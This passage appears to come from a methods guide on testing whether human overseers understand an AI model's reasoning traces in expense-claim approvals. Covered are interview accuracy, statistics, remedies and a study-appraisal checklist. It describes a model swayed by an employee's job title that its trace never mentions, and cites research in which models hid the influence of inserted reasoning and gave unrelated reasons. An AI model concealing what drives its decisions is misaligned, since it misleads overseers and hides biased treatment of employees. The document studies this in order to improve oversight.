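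Finally, the interviewer explains the correct reading, answers questions and asks the overseer not to discuss the claim with colleagues until the study is over.

### How well the interview matched the test

Two coders who don't know the overseer's group, decisions or test score read her paraphrase and her answers to the open probes. They flag her if she treats the limit as a reason for the approval or denies that the note was a reason, and a third person settles any disagreement. They separately code what she thought the note said, because the prediction test doesn't cover it.

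Of the 40 overseers, 16 fail the prediction test. The interview flags 12 of those 16 and 4 of the other 24.

| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the interview | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

The margin-of-error formula used for larger groups is unreliable with so few people. A better choice is the Wilson interval, which for a proportion *p* of *n* people runs between

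( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: those who failed whom the interview flagged | 12 / 16 | 75% | 51% to 90% |
| Specificity: those who passed whom it did not flag | 20 / 24 | 83% | 64% to 93% |
| Flagged overseers who failed | 12 / 16 | 75% | 51% to 90% |

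Flagging 16 people at random would catch only six or seven of those who failed, so the interview does better than chance. But the intervals are wide, and the interview might catch anywhere from half to nine in ten of the people who fail the test.

The figure in the last row would also be lower in a better-trained office. If only 10% failed, the same interview would flag two people who passed for every one who failed.

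All three figures are calculated as if the prediction test were always right, although an overseer can pass by luck or fail for reasons unrelated to the trace. The figures therefore measure how far the interview agrees with the test. To find out which was right when the two disagreed, the team has to go back to what people said.

### The eight disagreements

Two of the four flagged overseers who passed had misread the model's reasoning but still made correct forecasts. One said that the claim went through because it was under the limit, but she used common sense to forecast refusals for the claims without a note or receipt, explaining that "nobody pays on nothing". The interview had correctly flagged her misreading, and the test needs cases in which the model behaves less sensibly. For example, if the model accepts any manager's note, the team could include a claim with a note that says only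 "Thanks for organising this."

The other two exposed a fault in the answer key. Both said that the claim "needed to be under the limit and have the note". The key rated the limit as hardly mattering, but the team had tested only the sentence about the limit, not the amount in the claim file. When the team now runs the model on a 520-dollar claim with the same note, the model approves it only 15% of the time. The key had treated the sentence and the amount as the same thing, when only the amount had much influence.

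Three of the four overseers who failed without being flagged gave a sound account of the trace. They said that the note had made up for the missing receipt, but forecast that the model would approve very small claims without a receipt. They had to guess, because the trace contains nothing about small claims. One of Hong and Roth's participants had the same difficulty, also without misreading the explanation, with a question about whether a dealer could buy a Boeing 737. According to the explanation, the purchase was possible "if all conditions align", but the new question changed the conditions, and the participant couldn't tell what the model would do.

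The fourth overseer told the interviewer that the note was the deciding factor, then admitted that she was working it out as she spoke. She may well have misread the trace when she made her decision and corrected herself because of the questions.

Correcting the table for the two overseers scored incorrectly because of the faulty key would raise specificity to 22 out of 24, or 92%, but that figure would be biased. A team that re-examines only the disagreements can only make the two methods agree more, because it never looks for mistakes in the cases where they already agreed. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on its problems.

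The team should instead correct the key and recode all 40 interviews. Suppose one of the 12 flagged overseers who failed had also said that the claim needed both the note and an amount under the limit. The interview would then have flagged 11 of the 16 who failed. Sensitivity would drop to 69% and specificity would rise to 92%. The team should publish both versions of the table.

### Silent reading and thinking aloud

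Twenty overseers read silently and 20 thought aloud. The correct decision was to hold the payment because no manager had confirmed the amount.

| | Silent | Thinking aloud | Difference and margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the payment | 9 of 20 (45%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 20 points, plus or minus 30 |
| Passed the prediction test | 11 of 20 (55%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 10 points, plus or minus 30 |

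The observed difference was 20 points, but the true effect on decisions could be anything from a 10-point drop to a 50-point rise. The team can rule out only a very large effect and can't tell whether thinking aloud improved decisions at all.

The study would need about 94 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. Showing that talking makes little difference would take more people. If the team decides in advance to ignore effects of up to ten points, the whole interval has to fall within ten points of zero. That would take about 185 people in each group, even if both groups did equally well, with about 60% holding the payment.

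Because the study has only 40 people, the team should report the groups separately and rely on the silent group for any estimate of how overseers decide at work. The think-aloud recordings can still show where people went wrong. In one of them, an overseer reads out "a manager's note explains", says "right, approved by the manager", and moves on, so the team can see which phrase to change.

### Choosing what to change

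Eighteen overseers wrongly released the payment, and the interviews suggest three reasons why. A further experiment on the model reveals a problem that careful reading would not solve.

| What the team finds | Invented evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Several people misread the same words | 11 of the 18 thought that the manager had confirmed the amount | Rewrite the explanation |
| People read the trace correctly but don't know a rule | 4 knew that the note gave only the purpose, but thought that was enough | Train the overseers |
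| People know what to check but don't do it at working speed | 3 knew the rule and understood the note when asked, but had skimmed it | Change the task |
| Something missing from the trace affects the decision | Changing the employee's job title in the file cuts approvals from 90% to 40%, but no trace mentions the title | Stop relying on the trace |

The team should deal with the last problem first. Rewriting an explanation that leaves out a deciding factor would make it easier to follow but no more faithful, and overseers might trust it more.

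If the trace is sound, it's best to start by addressing the 11 misreadings. The display could show, "The note gives the purpose of the purchase. Nobody has confirmed the amount." The second sentence isn't in the trace, so it has to come from a separate check of the claim file and shouldn't look like part of the model's reasoning.

The original wording should remain available too. Felder and colleagues warn that ordinary summaries cut readers off from the source, so their display links every summary to the steps behind it. Four experts who tried early versions all read the overview first and opened only the details they wanted. An unconfirmed amount therefore belongs in the overview, where overseers will see it even if they open nothing else. Felder and colleagues also say they make no claim about how accurately a trace reflects what happens inside the model.

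Making a trace easier to read may not be enough. Schröppel designed a format with separate steps so that readers would not have to organise a long text while checking it, but an overseer who finds checking easier can still miss that nobody confirmed the amount. So the team should judge the new display by whether overseers hold the right payments, not by whether they like it.

Training suits the four overseers who didn't know the rule. They could practise on pairs of claims that differ only in whether the manager confirms the amount, and learn after each pair whether they were right. Training would be a poor remedy for the 11 who misread the note, because new staff would keep misreading it until they were trained too.

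For the three who skimmed, the payment screen could require the name of the person who confirmed the amount before it allows a release. The team could also use what Warren and colleagues describe as cognitive forcing, in which people have to make their own judgement before they see the AI system's answer. Both take time, so the team should measure how many claims overseers get through as well as how many they get right.

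If the job title is affecting decisions without appearing in the trace, asking the model for its reasons is unlikely to help. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, researchers inserted short pieces of reasoning into three models' traces. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but when the researchers asked about the most extreme insertions, more than 90% of the models' replies did not disclose their influence and gave unrelated reasons instead. Having a second overseer read the same trace wouldn't help either, because the trace wouldn't mention the job title.

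Overseers could instead check the claim file against the rules, without seeing the trace. The fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues gives some reason to think this can work. Among participants who saw only the AI system's verdict and certainty, 83% opened every evidence document, compared with 55% and 57% of those who also saw one of two kinds of explanation. Participants without an explanation followed the system's wrong predictions about as often as the other groups did (36% of the time, against 32% and 39%). But they could open the evidence with one click, which many overseers can't do.

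Someone also has to fix the model. An overseer who checks every claim against the rules may stop improper payments, but she won't notice that the model treats junior employees less favourably unless someone compares its decisions across many claims.

### Testing the remedy

The 40 overseers can't test the new display, because the interviewer has told them what the note left out. The team needs new people, and it should randomly assign them to the old display or the new one. It also needs new traces, because a display designed around one manager's note might fail on a hotel bill that shows the price but not the dates. Every new trace needs its own answer key, including a check for influences the trace doesn't mention.

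In the first study, 11 of 40 overseers (27.5%) misread the note and released the payment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 10%, the team needs about 75 people with each display. Some of the claims must be sound, as in the first study.

Willis's guide says that survey teams usually run as many rounds as they can, up to three or four, and that testing a questionnaire could go on forever. An overseer study will also reach a point where more interviews reveal too little to justify the effort. Before the retest, the team should decide what result would justify adopting the new display and what result would make it abandon the trace.

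### A version for a small team

A team of two with no access to the model's raw trace could still run a useful study by interviewing eight overseers in two rounds of four, using a single trace or summary and a quiet room. One person asks the questions while the other takes notes. Each overseer decides on the claim, answers the open probes about her own decision and what the text says, and then paraphrases the text without being able to see it. The team leaves out the prediction test, the think-aloud group and every question about what influenced the model, because it has no answer key for influence.

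Before the interviews, two people separately write down what the text says, and someone who knows the rules writes down the correct decision. If several of the first four overseers misread the same phrase, the team changes it and shows the new version to the next four, much as Warren and colleagues did with their task. Willis writes in his guide that a round can be as short as four interviews if they reveal an obvious major problem.

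Eight interviews will probably find a common misreading but could easily miss a rarer one. If an interview detects an overseer's misreading half the time, eight interviews have a 90% chance of revealing one that half of all overseers share, but only a 57% chance if a fifth of them share it. The second figure is optimistic because it assumes that the text stays the same in both rounds. A small team can report that it found a problem and changed the wording, but not that overseers understand the model.

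Researchers can code eight sets of notes without software. Automation becomes attractive in studies with hundreds of participants, and *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025) proposes automated coding of think-aloud recordings for studies of that size. It traces the idea to Waterman and Newell in 1971.

### A checklist for someone else's study

Readers usually find it hard to tell from a published report whether a study like this was sound. Willis and Boeije found that authors who follow a reporting checklist may still give no reasons for what they did. The questions below therefore cover what would count against the findings.

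| Question | A worrying answer |
|---|---|
| When did the researchers fix the correct reading? | After they had heard the interviews |
| How do they know what influenced the model? | They, or another AI model, read the trace |
| Who took part, and how many refused? | Students stood in for overseers, or most of the staff declined |
| What did participants know about the interviewer? | The interviewer was their manager or had designed the display |
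| What had participants heard before each answer? | The report omits the exact questions or their order |
| Did the coders know the test scores or decisions? | Yes, or the report doesn't say |
| How often did the interview miss a misreading, and how often did it invent one? | The report answers only half of this |
| What happened when two measures disagreed? | The researchers rechecked only those cases and changed the results |
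| Did thinking aloud change performance? | A small study found "no significant difference", with no interval |
| Did the remedy improve decisions? | The same people liked the new display better |

The questions about refusals and interviewers come from COREQ, a general checklist for interview studies that researchers sometimes complete alongside the *Cognitive Interviewing Reporting Framework (CIRF)*. The questions about coders and errors apply standards from medicine. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course text, recommends that whoever measures the outcome should not know the result of the test under study. It also tells readers to be suspicious of a report that gives only sensitivity or only specificity, because a test can easily score high on one at the expense of the other. For example, an interviewer who flagged all 40 overseers would catch all 16 who failed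 but would also wrongly flag the other 24.
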